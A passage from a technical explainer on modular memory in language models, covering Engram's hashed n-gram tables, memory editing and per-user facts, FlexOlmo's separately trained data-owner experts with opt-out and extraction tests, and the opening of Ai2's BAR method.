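Co-LMLM searches its store with vectors but retrieves readable text. In the designs below, the stored entries are also vectors, and gradient descent sets them along with the model's other weights. People can't read these entries as they would a document or a triplet. The entries still form a module, because an engineer can detach the memory, enlarge it or change individual entries while every other weight stays fixed.

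The main example is Engram, which Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University introduced in January 2026 in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. The paper starts from an inefficiency in ordinary transformers. When one such model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales", its vector at "Wales" represents only a country in the first few layers. The vector comes to represent the royal title in layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself in layer 6. The phrase nearly always means the same thing, so the model uses several layers to compute something it could look up.

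### One phrase through the lookup

Engram looks up n-grams, which are short sequences of n tokens. Suppose the model has just read "Wales" in "Princess of Wales", and that each word is one token.

The first step, token compression, gives the same number to tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space, so "Princess" and "princess" count as one token. This cuts a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%, to about 99,000.

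Engram then takes the sequences that end at the current token, "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales". A table can't have a row for every possible sequence, because 99,000 tokens form almost 10 billion pairs and about a million billion triplets. Engram instead uses a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns the token numbers into a row number.

In a simplified version, "of" is token 7, "Wales" is token 95, and the table has 11 rows. The calculation 3 × 7 + 5 × 95 gives 496, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, so "of Wales" uses row 1. If "cup" is token 20 and "final" is token 30, then 3 × 20 + 5 × 30 gives 210, which also leaves 1. The two unrelated phrases therefore share a row, which is called a collision. To reduce the effect of collisions, Engram uses eight hash functions for each sequence length, each with its own table, so although many phrases share a row in one table,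 few share rows in all eight. In a second table with 17 rows, for example, the same sums leave remainders of 3 and 6, so the two phrases use different rows.

At "Wales", Engram therefore fetches 16 short vectors, eight for each sequence, and joins them into one memory vector. Two learned matrices turn this into a key k and a value v. The memory vector is the same wherever the phrase occurs, although the phrase may mean different things (the Milky Way is a galaxy and also a chocolate bar). A gate therefore compares the key with h, the model's current vector at that position, which already reflects the earlier text:

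α = σ(h·k / √d).

Here d is the number of coordinates, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Engram first normalises h and k to length √d, leaving aside some learned scaling, so the score equals √d times the cosine of the angle between them. With 2,560 coordinates, a cosine of 0.05 gives a gate of 0.93 and a cosine of −0.05 gives 0.07, so a small change in the cosine is enough to open or close the gate. The model adds αv to h, with a small adjustment based on neighbouring positions, and continues as usual.

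Cheng, Tian and colleagues plotted the gate and found it most open at the ends of phrases such as "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way" and "Princess of Wales". But their model has eight gates per token, and they plotted the ones that best matched such patterns. Some of the others showed no interpretable pattern.

### Why the table can sit in cheaper memory

Engram's row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the system can calculate them before the model starts and fetch the rows while the first layers run. The table can therefore stay in a server's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper and more plentiful than the memory on a graphics processor. When Cheng, Tian and colleagues attached a table of 100 billion parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model in this way, the model generated text only 2.8% more slowly. In a mixture of experts, by contrast, the router needs the model's internal vector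 before it can choose an expert, so every expert has to be in memory that can be read quickly.

Lookups transfer very little data. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL*, put the amount at 5 kilobytes per token for each layer with a lookup. At 70,000 tokens per second and two such layers, this comes to 0.7 gigabytes per second, about 1% of what a current connection inside a server can carry. Timing is the harder constraint, because a lookup in the second layer has to finish in the roughly 56 microseconds that the first layer takes to run. Ma and colleagues met this limit even with the table in a memory pool shared by several servers. In their emulation, throughput was 9% lower with the shared pool than without Engram, and 8% lower with the table in the server's own memory.

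### Against a mixture of experts of the same size

Cheng, Tian and colleagues compared two models trained on the same 262 billion tokens. Each had 26.7 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion were active per token. The first was an ordinary mixture of experts with 72 routed experts per layer. The second, Engram-27B, had 55 routed experts per layer and used the saved parameters for a memory of 5.7 billion parameters. A third model, Engram-40B, had the same experts as Engram-27B and a memory of 18.5 billion parameters.

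| Test | Mixture of experts | Engram-27B | Engram-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad exam) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| MATH | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (little-known subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |

Surprisingly for a memory, Engram helped more with reasoning than with obscure facts. Cheng, Tian and colleagues attribute the gain in reasoning to depth. The lookup replaces computation that would otherwise take several early layers, which leaves more layers for everything else. By one measure of similarity, the vectors in layer 5 of Engram-27B most resemble those in about layer 12 of the mixture-of-experts model. The weak result on PopQA makes sense because the two 27B models have the same number of parameters, so they probably have about as much room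 for facts, wherever those parameters are. An LMLM's database, by contrast, adds room outside the model.

Cheng, Tian and colleagues also measured how best to divide parameters between experts and memory. They kept the total number and the number active per token fixed, and varied the share of inactive parameters given to each. The loss followed a U-shaped curve and was lowest when memory received 20% to 25%. In a model with 9.9 billion parameters, about 8.9 billion of them inactive, that is roughly 2 billion for the memory table. With that split, the loss was 1.711, compared with 1.725 with experts alone. Giving 60% to memory was about as good as giving it nothing. A table evidently can't replace computation, but a lookup can do some of the experts' work more efficiently.

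However, the gain is not guaranteed. In *Memory Grafting*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained smaller models with a similar split. At 2.8 billion parameters, Engram averaged 52.4% on nine tests, compared with 52.0% for the plain mixture of experts. At 0.92 billion, Engram averaged 45.0%, compared with 45.6% for the plain mixture, mainly because of one test of yes-or-no questions.

### In a released model

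DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion ordinary parameters and 196 billion in Engram tables. There are two lookup layers, three sequence lengths (two, three and four tokens) and eight tables for each length, with about 16 million rows of 256 numbers per table:

2 × 3 × 8 × 16 million × 256 ≈ 196 billion.

For each token, the model reads about 12,000 of these numbers.

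DeepSeek uses the name "Flash" for its smaller models, but DeepSeek (2026) announced in September that it was phasing out its flagship, V4-Pro, and would send all requests for it to V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro was ready. The weights of V4.1-Flash are free to download, and Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a guide to running the model locally, recommends leaving the tables on a solid-state drive.

V4.1-Flash differs from its predecessors in many ways, so its scores can't be used to measure how much Engram contributes, but they fit the pattern in the smaller experiments. Before fine-tuning, V4.1-Flash outscored V4-Pro 74.1% to 73.5% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On SimpleQA Verified, which tests obscure facts, it scored 42.3% and the much larger V4-Pro scored 55.2%.

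### Choosing entries by topic or by similarity

Engram finds entries by exact wording. Two related designs use other kinds of address.

Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, sorted 3.2 billion documents by topic into 16 clusters, divided each into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this until the tree had four levels. Clusters can have their own blocks of parameters, with larger blocks for broader topics. The system uses a question's embedding to choose a path down the tree, then adds the blocks along that path to the feed-forward layers of a small "anchor" model. This mainly benefits phones and other devices with little fast memory, since the blocks can stay in slower storage until a question on their topic comes up.

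A 160-million-parameter model improved from 34.1% to 40.3% on tests of specific knowledge when it was given 18 million parameters fetched from a bank of 4.6 billion. An ordinary model with 410 million parameters scored 40.9%. The gains were largest for rare facts. A 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the correct atomic number for only 17% of the elements that its training text mentioned least often, and for 83% when memory blocks about a tenth of its size were added. Pouransari and colleagues argue that ordinary training overwrites rare facts with updates from unrelated text, while a memory block receives updates only from documents on similar topics.

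Memory layers replace a feed-forward block with a large pool of learned keys and values. The model computes a query vector, finds the keys most similar to it by dot product, and adds up their values, weighted by a softmax. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a pool of a million slots in a 1.3-billion-parameter model to learn new facts without catastrophic forgetting.

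Their method updates only the slots that are specific to the new text. Each slot's score is its share of the lookups in the current batch, multiplied by

log[(B + 1) / (b + 1)],

where B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text and b is the number of those that used the slot. With 1,000 sample batches, a slot that appeared in nine has a multiplier of log(1001/10), or 4.6. A slot that appeared in all of them has a multiplier of zero, so the new fact can't change it, however often the new text uses it. The method then trains the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

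Learning 1,000 quiz facts this way lowered the model's score on Natural Questions by 11%, compared with 89% for ordinary fine-tuning and 71% for LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights that modify matrices throughout the model. The selection of slots mattered, because training every slot that the new text used still caused forgetting. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) extends the approach to models originally trained without memory layers.

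### Switching the memory off

To see what Engram's table holds, Cheng, Tian and colleagues suppressed its output in the trained model and changed nothing else. The model kept 29% to 44% of its original score on tests of factual knowledge, with the lowest share on TriviaQA. It kept 81% to 93% on reading comprehension tests, where the answer is in the text provided.

Cheng, Tian and colleagues conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge. Their experiment better supports a weaker claim, that this model depends on its table. The rest of the model had always trained with the table attached, so some of the drop in scores may occur because later layers expect vectors that are no longer there. The researchers acknowledge this mismatch, so they focused on the two kinds of test with the clearest results. The mixture-of-experts model trained without a table scored nearly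 as well on TriviaQA, which suggests that a model can store these facts without one. The model with a table still runs after a developer removes it, but it performs much worse than a model trained without one.

### Rewriting single rows

Changing one fact is more promising, because anyone can calculate which rows a phrase such as "capital of Kazakhstan" will use. It is still difficult, because other phrases use some of the same rows and other wordings of the same question use different ones.

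*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems in LongCat-Flash-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model with a similar n-gram memory. The model first writes several rewordings of the fact. EngramEdit then searches for a change to the memory's output that makes the model give the new answer to every rewording, much as ROME searches for a new value. It divides that change among the rows, with a larger penalty for changing the rows of short or common sequences.

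Suppose the output at "Kazakhstan" has to change by 1, and two rows contribute to it. The row for "of Kazakhstan" has a penalty of 0.9 and the row for "capital of Kazakhstan" has a penalty of 0.1. The editor chooses the changes u₁ and u₂ that minimise

(u₁ + u₂ − 1)² + 0.9u₁² + 0.1u₂².

The solution is about 0.09 for the first row and 0.83 for the second. A sentence about the president of Kazakhstan uses only the first row, so it receives less than a tenth of the change.

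The table gives results after 2,000 successive edits from CounterFact, in percent. MoEEdit changes the experts' weights.

| Method | Edited prompts | Reworded prompts | Similar subjects that should not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 94.9 | 63.6 | 43.8 |
| MoEEdit | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuning only the subject's memory rows | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
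| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

Fine-tuning the right rows without the extra mechanisms leaves other subjects almost unchanged, so that benefit comes from the memory's design. The extra mechanisms are needed to handle reworded prompts. About 2% of the reworded prompts used none of the edited rows, and these accounted for half of the failures.

The model could also use the new facts in reasoning. On MQuAKE's chained questions, EngramEdit was nearly three times as accurate as the next best method when the model wrote out its steps, but only about as accurate as fine-tuning when it answered directly. As with ROME, the written steps contain the names that trigger the edits.

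This is among the best evidence so far that a model's own parameters can pass an update test. However, it rests on the older benchmarks, and the longest run had 5,000 edits, far fewer than MindBridge's 60,000. When Cai and colleagues switched off the edits for a fact, the model went back to preferring the original answer, so the results also don't show that the old fact is gone.

### Facts that belong to one user

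In *User as Engram*, Li (2026) used the rows to add private facts instead of correcting public ones. DeepSeek had not yet released a model with Engram, so Li trained four small ones, the largest with 1.2 billion parameters. Each fact takes up about 16 rows. When a user sends a request, the server saves the original rows, writes in that user's versions, runs the model and restores the originals.

In Li's tests, a written fact changed the model's internal vectors where its trigger words ended and left them exactly the same at every other position in the sentence. Training a LoRA on a user's facts more than tripled the model's loss on unrelated text, while writing facts into memory rows left the loss practically unchanged. A hundred facts took up 88 kilobytes as rows, compared with 14.2 megabytes for the LoRA. Restoring the saved rows gives back the original model, so a fact can be removed completely,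 but only if someone added it after training and kept track of it.

The limits come from matching on words. Li stored pairs of facts such as "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex", then asked where the doctor works. The model was right 90.6% of the time when the question happened to end in the same words as the second fact, and 12.9% of the time when it didn't. If two sets of facts have the same trigger words, the later set overwrites the earlier one. Facts also interfere with one another as they accumulate. With 1,000 facts stored for one user, the model's first choice was right only 35% of the time.

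### Entries from another model

Most of these memories work only with the model they were trained with. Cheng, Guan and colleagues instead filled a table with vectors from a different model. They took the million most common sequences of each length from two to four tokens, ran the larger model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on each one, and stored its internal vector for the last token. The new model learns how to convert these vectors and when to use them, but never changes the stored vectors themselves. It uses an ordinary Engram table for other sequences.

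The 2.8-billion-parameter version averaged 53.9% on the nine tests, compared with 52.4% for Engram alone. The smaller version scored 47.0%, ahead of the mixture-of-experts model that had beaten Engram alone. Learned entries can therefore move between models, but the receiving model has to train with them.

### What nobody designed these memories to do

A learned memory is harder to audit than a database. Auditors can list the rows that a phrase uses, but the numbers in those rows can't be read as a fact, and several phrases may have shaped them. Auditors must run a large collection of text through the hash functions to find out which phrases share a row. Cheng, Guan and colleagues' table is easier to trace because it uses exact matching and each row belongs to one known phrase, but the rows still contain vectors.

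Deleting what the model learned in training is harder still. Erasing the rows for "of Wales" would affect everything else that uses them, and the facts may also be stored in the experts. Pouransari and colleagues suggest that their design could link the owner of some training data to particular blocks, which a developer could then delete or restrict. But even at the finest level, their 65,536 clusters average about 49,000 documents each, so deleting a block would remove some of what the model learned from all the documents in its cluster. Each document has also trained the broader blocks above it and possibly the anchor model. Pouransari and colleagues say that editing and privacy were not the focus of their work, and they call their results on blocking memories preliminary.

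Efficiency explains most of the design choices. Hashing mixes unrelated phrases, but it keeps the table to a fixed size. People can't read the vectors, but the model can use them without using any of its input for retrieved text. Efficiency also affects where the lookup is placed. A single Engram module lowered the loss most in the second layer, where it saves the most work, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes spacing its two modules to balance memory use across the training hardware. Li found that the early lookup was a poor place to write new facts. With the same effort, recall fell from 100% to about a quarter because all the later layers reworked the change.

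## FlexOlmo: experts trained by separate data owners

Deleting one document from a learned memory is hard because many documents change the same entries during training. A developer can avoid this problem by deciding before training which text may change which parameters. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in July 2025, gives each data owner a separate expert in a mixture-of-experts model. Each expert starts as a copy of public weights and is then changed only by its owner's text, so removing the expert should also remove that owner's data from the model.

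FlexOlmo is designed for organisations that will not hand over their data but might let it improve a shared model. Ai2's *Introducing FlexOlmo* (2025) mentions healthcare, government and finance, and lists what deters such owners from contributing to ordinary training: they have to decide once whether to include their data, they can't reverse the decision, and they get no credit afterwards.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) also describes cases where access should depend on the user. A coding assistant might use a company's internal code only for engineers who are allowed to see it. Researchers who want to detect abusive language might need an expert trained on toxic text, but the public version should leave that expert out. An operator could meet both needs by switching experts on and off for each user.

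In federated learning, the best-known way to train on data that stays with its owners, the owners train one model together and regularly combine their parameter updates. They must all train on the same schedule, and the result is a single set of weights from which no owner can easily withdraw.

### Earlier ways to keep training data apart

The idea of dividing data so that it can be removed later comes from research on unlearning. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2019) proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions, for example by a vote. With a million records in 20 equal shards, deleting one record means retraining one model on 49,999 records. The other 19 models weren't trained on that record, so the removal is exact. But one organisation still has to collect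 all the data, and each model learns from only a twentieth of it.

DEMix, from 2021, applied a similar division inside a language model. Every layer had one feed-forward expert for each domain, such as news or medical papers, and each training text went to the expert that matched its domain label. Developers could add or remove experts later, but the attention layers were shared and trained on all the domains together. The original training therefore needed pooled data, and removing an expert did not erase what the shared layers had learned from its domain.

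Branch-Train-Merge (BTM), from 2022, removed the shared layers. Each contributor copies a seed model and trains the whole copy on one domain. The system then combines the copies' predictions, giving more weight to models that assign the input text a higher probability. Only the seed model needs joint training. Because the system combines only the final predictions, one model can't use another's intermediate results, and the system has to run several complete models for each token.

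Branch-Train-MiX (BTX), from 2024, starts with the same separate training but then combines the copies into a single mixture-of-experts model, using their feed-forward blocks as experts and averaging their attention layers. The new router hasn't been trained with these experts, and the averaged layers don't quite suit any of them, so BTX finishes by training the merged model on all the contributors' data combined. Owners who can't share their data therefore can't use BTX. FlexOlmo is an attempt to get a working router without this joint training.

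### How separately trained experts learn to fit

The process starts with a public model that everyone can download. Shi and colleagues trained one with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text. An owner then follows four steps, without contacting the other owners:

1. In every layer, make a second copy of the public model's feed-forward block. The layer now has two experts, one public and one private.
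2. Freeze the public expert, the attention layers and everything else inherited from the public model.
3. Create a router row for the private expert, which is the list of numbers that determines its score for each token. The row starts as the average embedding of 1,000 of the owner's documents, computed with a ready-made embedding model.
4. Train the private expert and its router row on the owner's data, while the public expert's row stays fixed.

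The frozen public model serves as an anchor. Owners never see each other's experts, but every expert learns to work with the same public expert and attention layers, so the experts' outputs should be fairly compatible. In the experiments, each owner trained its expert for 50 billion tokens.

To merge the experts, the operator puts them side by side in each layer and stacks their router rows into one matrix. With n owners and vectors of length h, the matrix has h columns and n + 1 rows, the first of which belongs to the public expert. The layer then works like any other mixture-of-experts layer, and the merged model needs no further training.

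One problem is that each owner's row has only ever competed with the public row. A news publisher's row has learned to separate news from general web text, but not from academic papers about politics. Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative number, the bias bᵢ, to each private expert's score. The router prefers expert i to the public expert for the token vector x only if

rᵢ·x + bᵢ > r_pub·x,

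where rᵢ and r_pub are the two router rows. Because a private expert has to win by a margin, training should draw a tighter boundary around its owner's kind of text, which leaves less overlap with other owners.

### One token, before and after a withdrawal

Suppose the merged model has four experts and runs two for each token. It is processing an article about the renaming of Kazakhstan's capital, and the current token has the vector (1, 2). Every private expert has a bias of −0.5. The softmax applies only to the scores of the two chosen experts.

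| Expert | Router row | Score after bias | Weight with the news expert | Weight without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | (1, 0.5) | 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| News | (0.5, 1.5) | 3.0 | 0.73 | removed |
| Academic | (0, 1) | 1.5 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Mathematics | (1, −0.5) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

At first, the news expert contributes the most to the output. If the publisher withdraws, the operator deletes the news expert and its router row from every layer. The public expert then contributes the most, followed by the academic expert, which had narrowly missed being selected before. The remaining rows and experts don't change.

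Deleting an expert is riskier in an ordinary mixture of experts, because joint training has adapted the rest of the model to it. In FlexOlmo, no other part was trained with the publisher's news expert, so deleting it leaves exactly the model that the other owners would have built if the publisher had never joined.

### What the combined model can do

Shi and colleagues tested the method with seven "closed" datasets: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. These stood in for secret data, since no outside organisation contributed any. The news and creative writing came from a public web crawl, and the academic papers were open-access. The Reddit set was the most heavily processed. Shi and colleagues used MMLU exam questions to find academically relevant forums, then had GPT-4o mini turn the posts into exam questions.

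The stand-ins were also easy to tell apart. A small classifier could distinguish each from the public text with more than 95% accuracy. Routing between experts from two hospitals with similar patient records would be harder.

The full model has eight experts, including the public one, and runs four for each token. It has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active. The next table shows some of its scores on 31 tasks. The third column gives the score of a model trained further on the most relevant closed set alone. BTM here combines the two best-matching models for each input.

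| Test | Public model | One closed set | BTM | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 23.1 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 21.0 | 24.0 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 73.6 | 80.7 |
| Poetry | 47.8 | 67.5 | 54.4 | 62.2 |
| Scientific papers | 48.1 | 52.0 | 46.3 | 54.3 |
| MMLU | 55.9 | 56.5 | 59.4 | 60.4 |
| Average of all categories | 42.4 | 41.8 at best | 47.6 | 52.4 |

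No model trained on a single closed set beat the public model on average, because each lost much of its general ability. The combined model kept that ability and gained most of the specialists' skills. It did better than the specialists on news and scientific papers but somewhat worse on mathematics, programming and poetry.

Shi and colleagues report an average relative gain of 41% over the public model, but the averages in their tables imply a smaller one. The average rises from 42.4 to 52.4, a gain of 24%, and in a smaller experiment with four experts the gain is 30%. Their other main figure, a 10.1% improvement over the best earlier merging method, matches the tables.

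The smaller experiment used the public expert and experts for mathematics, code and educational text, and evaluated models on 24 tasks. It also included ordinary mixture-of-experts models trained on all the data together.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| BTX, with its final training on public data only | 40.0 |
| Weighted average of the models' parameters ("model soup") | 42.2 |
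| BTM | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo without the frozen anchor | 38.8 |
| FlexOlmo | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo with optional router tuning | 47.8 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts, same training compute, half the data | 46.3 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts, all the data, twice the compute | 51.5 |

The anchor made the largest difference. When Shi and colleagues trained the experts without it, the average fell by almost 8 points, and the mathematics score dropped from 51.5 to 19.3. Removing the bias lowered the average by about 1 point. Starting the router rows from random numbers instead of document embeddings lowered it by more than that, because the trained rows ended up very similar to one another.

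FlexOlmo led by 1.5 points in the comparison at equal compute. This is a small margin for a test with only 100 questions per subtask, and Shi and colleagues report no error bars because repeating the training would have cost too much. When the ordinary model could use all the data, it was 3.7 points ahead, but it also had twice the training compute. Keeping the data apart therefore probably lowers performance, but the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the extra compute. BTX was also at a disadvantage because it normally finishes with training on pooled data, which this experiment ruled out.

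FlexOlmo also takes nearly three times as much computation per token as the original 7-billion-parameter public model when it runs four experts, each with about 4.3 billion parameters. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues added mathematics and code experts to a stronger public model. The combined model averaged 52.8, compared with 49.8 for OLMo 2 7B, an undivided model that started from the same checkpoint and had an equivalent training budget. But it needed 2.5 times as much computation to run.

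### Taking out the news expert

Shi and colleagues tested the opt-out by removing the news expert from the finished model, without retraining. The model's score for news writing fell and its scores on unrelated tasks barely changed, as should happen if the opt-out works.

The test gives little evidence, however, about whether information from the news articles was gone. In the news-writing task, the model continues an article from its first 32 tokens, and another language model grades the result for journalistic quality, coherence and clarity. Marks for style could fall or hold steady whether or not the model retained what the articles reported. The score also had little room to fall, because the public model had scored 76.0 without a news expert and the full model only 80.7.

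If only the news expert trained on the articles, deleting that expert removes everything the system learned from them. An auditor can check the training records to confirm that no other part of the system trained on the articles. This is better evidence than questioning the system, because the auditor doesn't have to guess which questions might reveal a leftover fact.

### What the opt-out covers

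Shi and colleagues state that removing an owner's module completely removes the associated data. This holds only for the owner's own copy of the data, under the training procedure described above.

As with SILO, the model may have learned the same information from another source. If a Reddit user summarised a news story, the Reddit expert may have learned the story too. Shi and colleagues made sure their datasets didn't overlap, but two different documents can still report the same fact.

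An opt-out also applies only to a whole expert. If one reporter wants one article removed, the publisher has to withdraw its entire news expert or retrain it without the article. As in SISA, the other experts don't need retraining, but retraining an expert on 50 billion tokens to remove one article takes a lot of compute.

The owner also has to trust whoever runs the model, because the expert is a file and anyone with a copy can keep using it after the owner withdraws. A hospital consortium could address this by contract. When anyone can download the model, as with most of the FlexOlmo experts, withdrawal can affect only future copies.

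If the operator uses the optional router tuning, later deleting the news expert does not restore the router rows that the group would have had without the publisher. Each owner trains a classifier to find public documents that resemble its private ones. After merging, the operator uses these documents, called proxy data, and other public text to adjust all the router rows together. No private text changes hands, but the news expert influences how the other rows change during tuning, and the publisher's data affects which proxy documents the operator uses.

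This trace is probably tiny. The seven remaining rows have 4,096 numbers each in 32 layers, about 900,000 in total, and they control only which experts run. It would be hard to store many news articles there. Still, some trace could remain, and Shi and colleagues did not test for it. An operator who needs exact removal can tune the router again without the departed owner, which took 5 billion tokens in the original experiment. Skipping the tuning altogether avoids this computation, and it lowered the full model's average score only from 52.4 to 51.3.

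### Can someone recover the training text?

Owners keep their documents but share weights trained on them. Language models sometimes repeat training text word for word, so the shared weights could expose parts of those documents. Shi and colleagues tested this risk with 10,000 documents from the mathematics set. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each document and generated ten continuations of 256 tokens each. They counted a document as extracted if at least one continuation was 90% similar to the original.

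| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, never trained on the mathematics set | 0.1% |
| Model trained on the mathematics set | 1.6% |
| FlexOlmo, including the mathematics expert | 0.7% |
| Check on the method: a model trained 100 times on a small set | 60% |

Ai2's announcement quotes only the 0.7%, which is the right figure for someone who can use only the combined model. But the owner gives the expert itself to the operator, who can run it without the others, so 1.6%, or 160 of the 10,000 documents, is more relevant to an owner deciding whether to take part. That rate may be acceptable for mathematics web pages, but not for patient records.

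Shi and colleagues consider these rates a likely upper bound, because they believed the mathematics set was their smallest and its expert had been trained on three passes through the data. But by their own count, the Reddit set had 9.9 billion tokens, about half the mathematics set's 20.3 billion. Training on 50 billion tokens would take about five passes through it. A determined attacker could also try more than ten continuations.

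For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy, a training method that adds noise so that no single record can noticeably affect the result. Each owner could decide separately whether to use it. Differential privacy usually makes a model less accurate. Shi and colleagues don't report results for an expert trained this way.

The router row also reveals something about the owner's data. Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026) object in *MetaMoE* that FlexOlmo exposes the average embedding of an owner's private data. The row starts as that average, but the owner shares it only after training has changed it. Even the original average, taken over 1,000 documents, would reveal more about their general subject than about any one of them.

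Observing which experts run may also leak information. *Characterizing Recoverable Expert-Utilization Signatures in Fine-Tuned Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports that patterns of expert use in fine-tuned models form a fingerprint of the training data, and that attackers can recover this fingerprint through ordinary queries. The finding is about mixture-of-experts models in general, but the pattern could be especially informative in FlexOlmo because each expert belongs to a known owner.

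### Credit for the owners

Ai2 also promises that owners will receive attribution whenever the model uses their data. The router's choices provide some evidence of this use, since text from a given domain tends to activate the matching expert. But the full model runs four of its eight experts for every token in every layer, whether or not their data matters to the answer. A payment scheme based on activity would therefore pay owners for many activations that are irrelevant to the answer.

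A better measure would be to run the model with and without an owner's expert and compare the probabilities it assigns to the answer, as REALM's retrieval utility does for a document. FlexOlmo makes this easy, although the model has to be run again for each owner. Even then, the comparison would trace a statement only to an expert trained on billions of tokens, not to a specific document.

### Independent tests and later versions

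Other researchers have used the released experts to check the results. *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) tested the public expert with six of the private ones, because the educational-text expert was not publicly available. On six groups of general benchmarks, the model averaged 45.5 with four experts active and 41.3 with all seven. With only the public and mathematics experts, it scored 47.8. Adding experts from more owners can therefore make a model worse at general tasks, even if each new expert is useful in its own field.

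These scores are lower than one would expect from the original paper. On the same six groups, Shi and colleagues' figures average 47.5 for the public model and 50.1 for the full FlexOlmo without router tuning. The missing expert and differences in test settings may explain some of the gap. The retest also left out the programming, news and poetry tasks, where specialists should help most.

Pirchert and colleagues then compressed the private experts by storing each one as a low-rank change to the public expert, much like a LoRA. The best version had less than a third of the total parameters and averaged 47.2, compared with 45.5 for the full-size experts. Only the mathematics expert clearly benefited from its full size. Owners could apparently contribute much smaller files, at least for general tasks. These may also have less room for memorised text.

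FlexOlmo's lead over simpler merging methods depends on the task. Jiang, Chen and Pan compared several methods on three image-recognition tasks and, separately, on three tests of common sense, using proxy data instead of private data for the router.

| Method | Images | Common sense, 3B model | Common sense, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model soup | 74.2 | 73.6 | 80.5 |
| BTM | 90.3 | 72.7 | 79.8 |
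| FlexOlmo | 92.9 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| MetaMoE | 94.5 | 74.4 | 81.6 |

Averaging the models' parameters worked badly on the image tasks, which covered pets, flowers and satellite photographs and had little in common. Averaging beat FlexOlmo on the tests of common sense, which are much more alike. This suggests that separate experts are most useful when the owners' data differ greatly. Kumaresan (2026), in *KALAVAI*, found something similar with small models that share a starting point. Combining the specialists helped more the further they had moved from that starting point, though this trend rests on only six experiments.

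Kumaresan's results also show why the router matters. Giving all the specialists equal weight was 1.2% worse than using the best one alone, while a router trained for 500 steps on mixed data was 7.7% better. Some owners can't share even a small amount of data for this training, a problem FlexOlmo's separate router rows are meant to avoid. When owners can pool their data, a larger undivided model may be better. One with 3.5 times the parameters of a single specialist, trained on all the data, gained 10.9%.

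Several critics think that FlexOlmo's separately trained router rows are its weak point. In *DistMoE*, Singha, Biondi and colleagues (2026) adapted FlexOlmo to models that handle images and text, and found that the routers fell short once the experts were combined. They suspect that different owners' experts produce outputs of different sizes, so their scores are not comparable. They add a stage before merging in which each owner independently adjusts its expert's output and router on its own data and some public text. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) extends separate training to later stages, including reinforcement learning.

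Jiang, Chen and Pan blame the proxy data instead. FlexOlmo picks the public documents that most resemble the private ones. These documents also tend to resemble one another, so the router trains on a narrow sample. Choosing more varied documents raised FlexOlmo's scores by 0.3 to 2.3 points. MetaMoE also ends by training the experts and the router together on everyone's proxy data. This makes withdrawal harder, because the experts may have adapted to one another, and deleting one no longer gives the model that the group would have built without it.

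## BAR: replacing one expert in a finished model

FlexOlmo's experts learned from ordinary text, as a model does in pretraining. A model needs several more stages of training to become a useful assistant. Mid-training continues pretraining on a smaller, higher-quality collection of text, often about one domain. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that pass an automatic check, such as a program that passes its tests.

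A developer who wants to make the finished assistant better at programming can retrain it with better programming data included from the start. This takes a lot of compute, as well as the original data and an early copy of the weights, which outside developers often don't have. Training the finished model further takes less compute but risks catastrophic forgetting.

Further training usually makes a model lose some abilities, but the amount varies and the damage is rarely severe. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 models with their earlier versions and counted the questions each model answered correctly before a training stage but incorrectly after it. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, though higher in models specialised in mathematics. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports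 that reinforcement learning can overwrite skills even when the training data stay the same, because the model's own progress changes which prompts it learns from.

Jacob Morrison and colleagues at Ai2 and two universities proposed an alternative in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, published in April 2026. Their method, Branch-Adapt-Route (BAR), trains a separate expert for each new skill, with its own course of training, and then combines the experts in one model.

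### Four experts and an anchor

Morrison and colleagues started with a finished 7-billion-parameter assistant based on Ai2's OLMo 2. They added experts for mathematics, code, tool use (writing structured calls to outside software) and safety (refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones).

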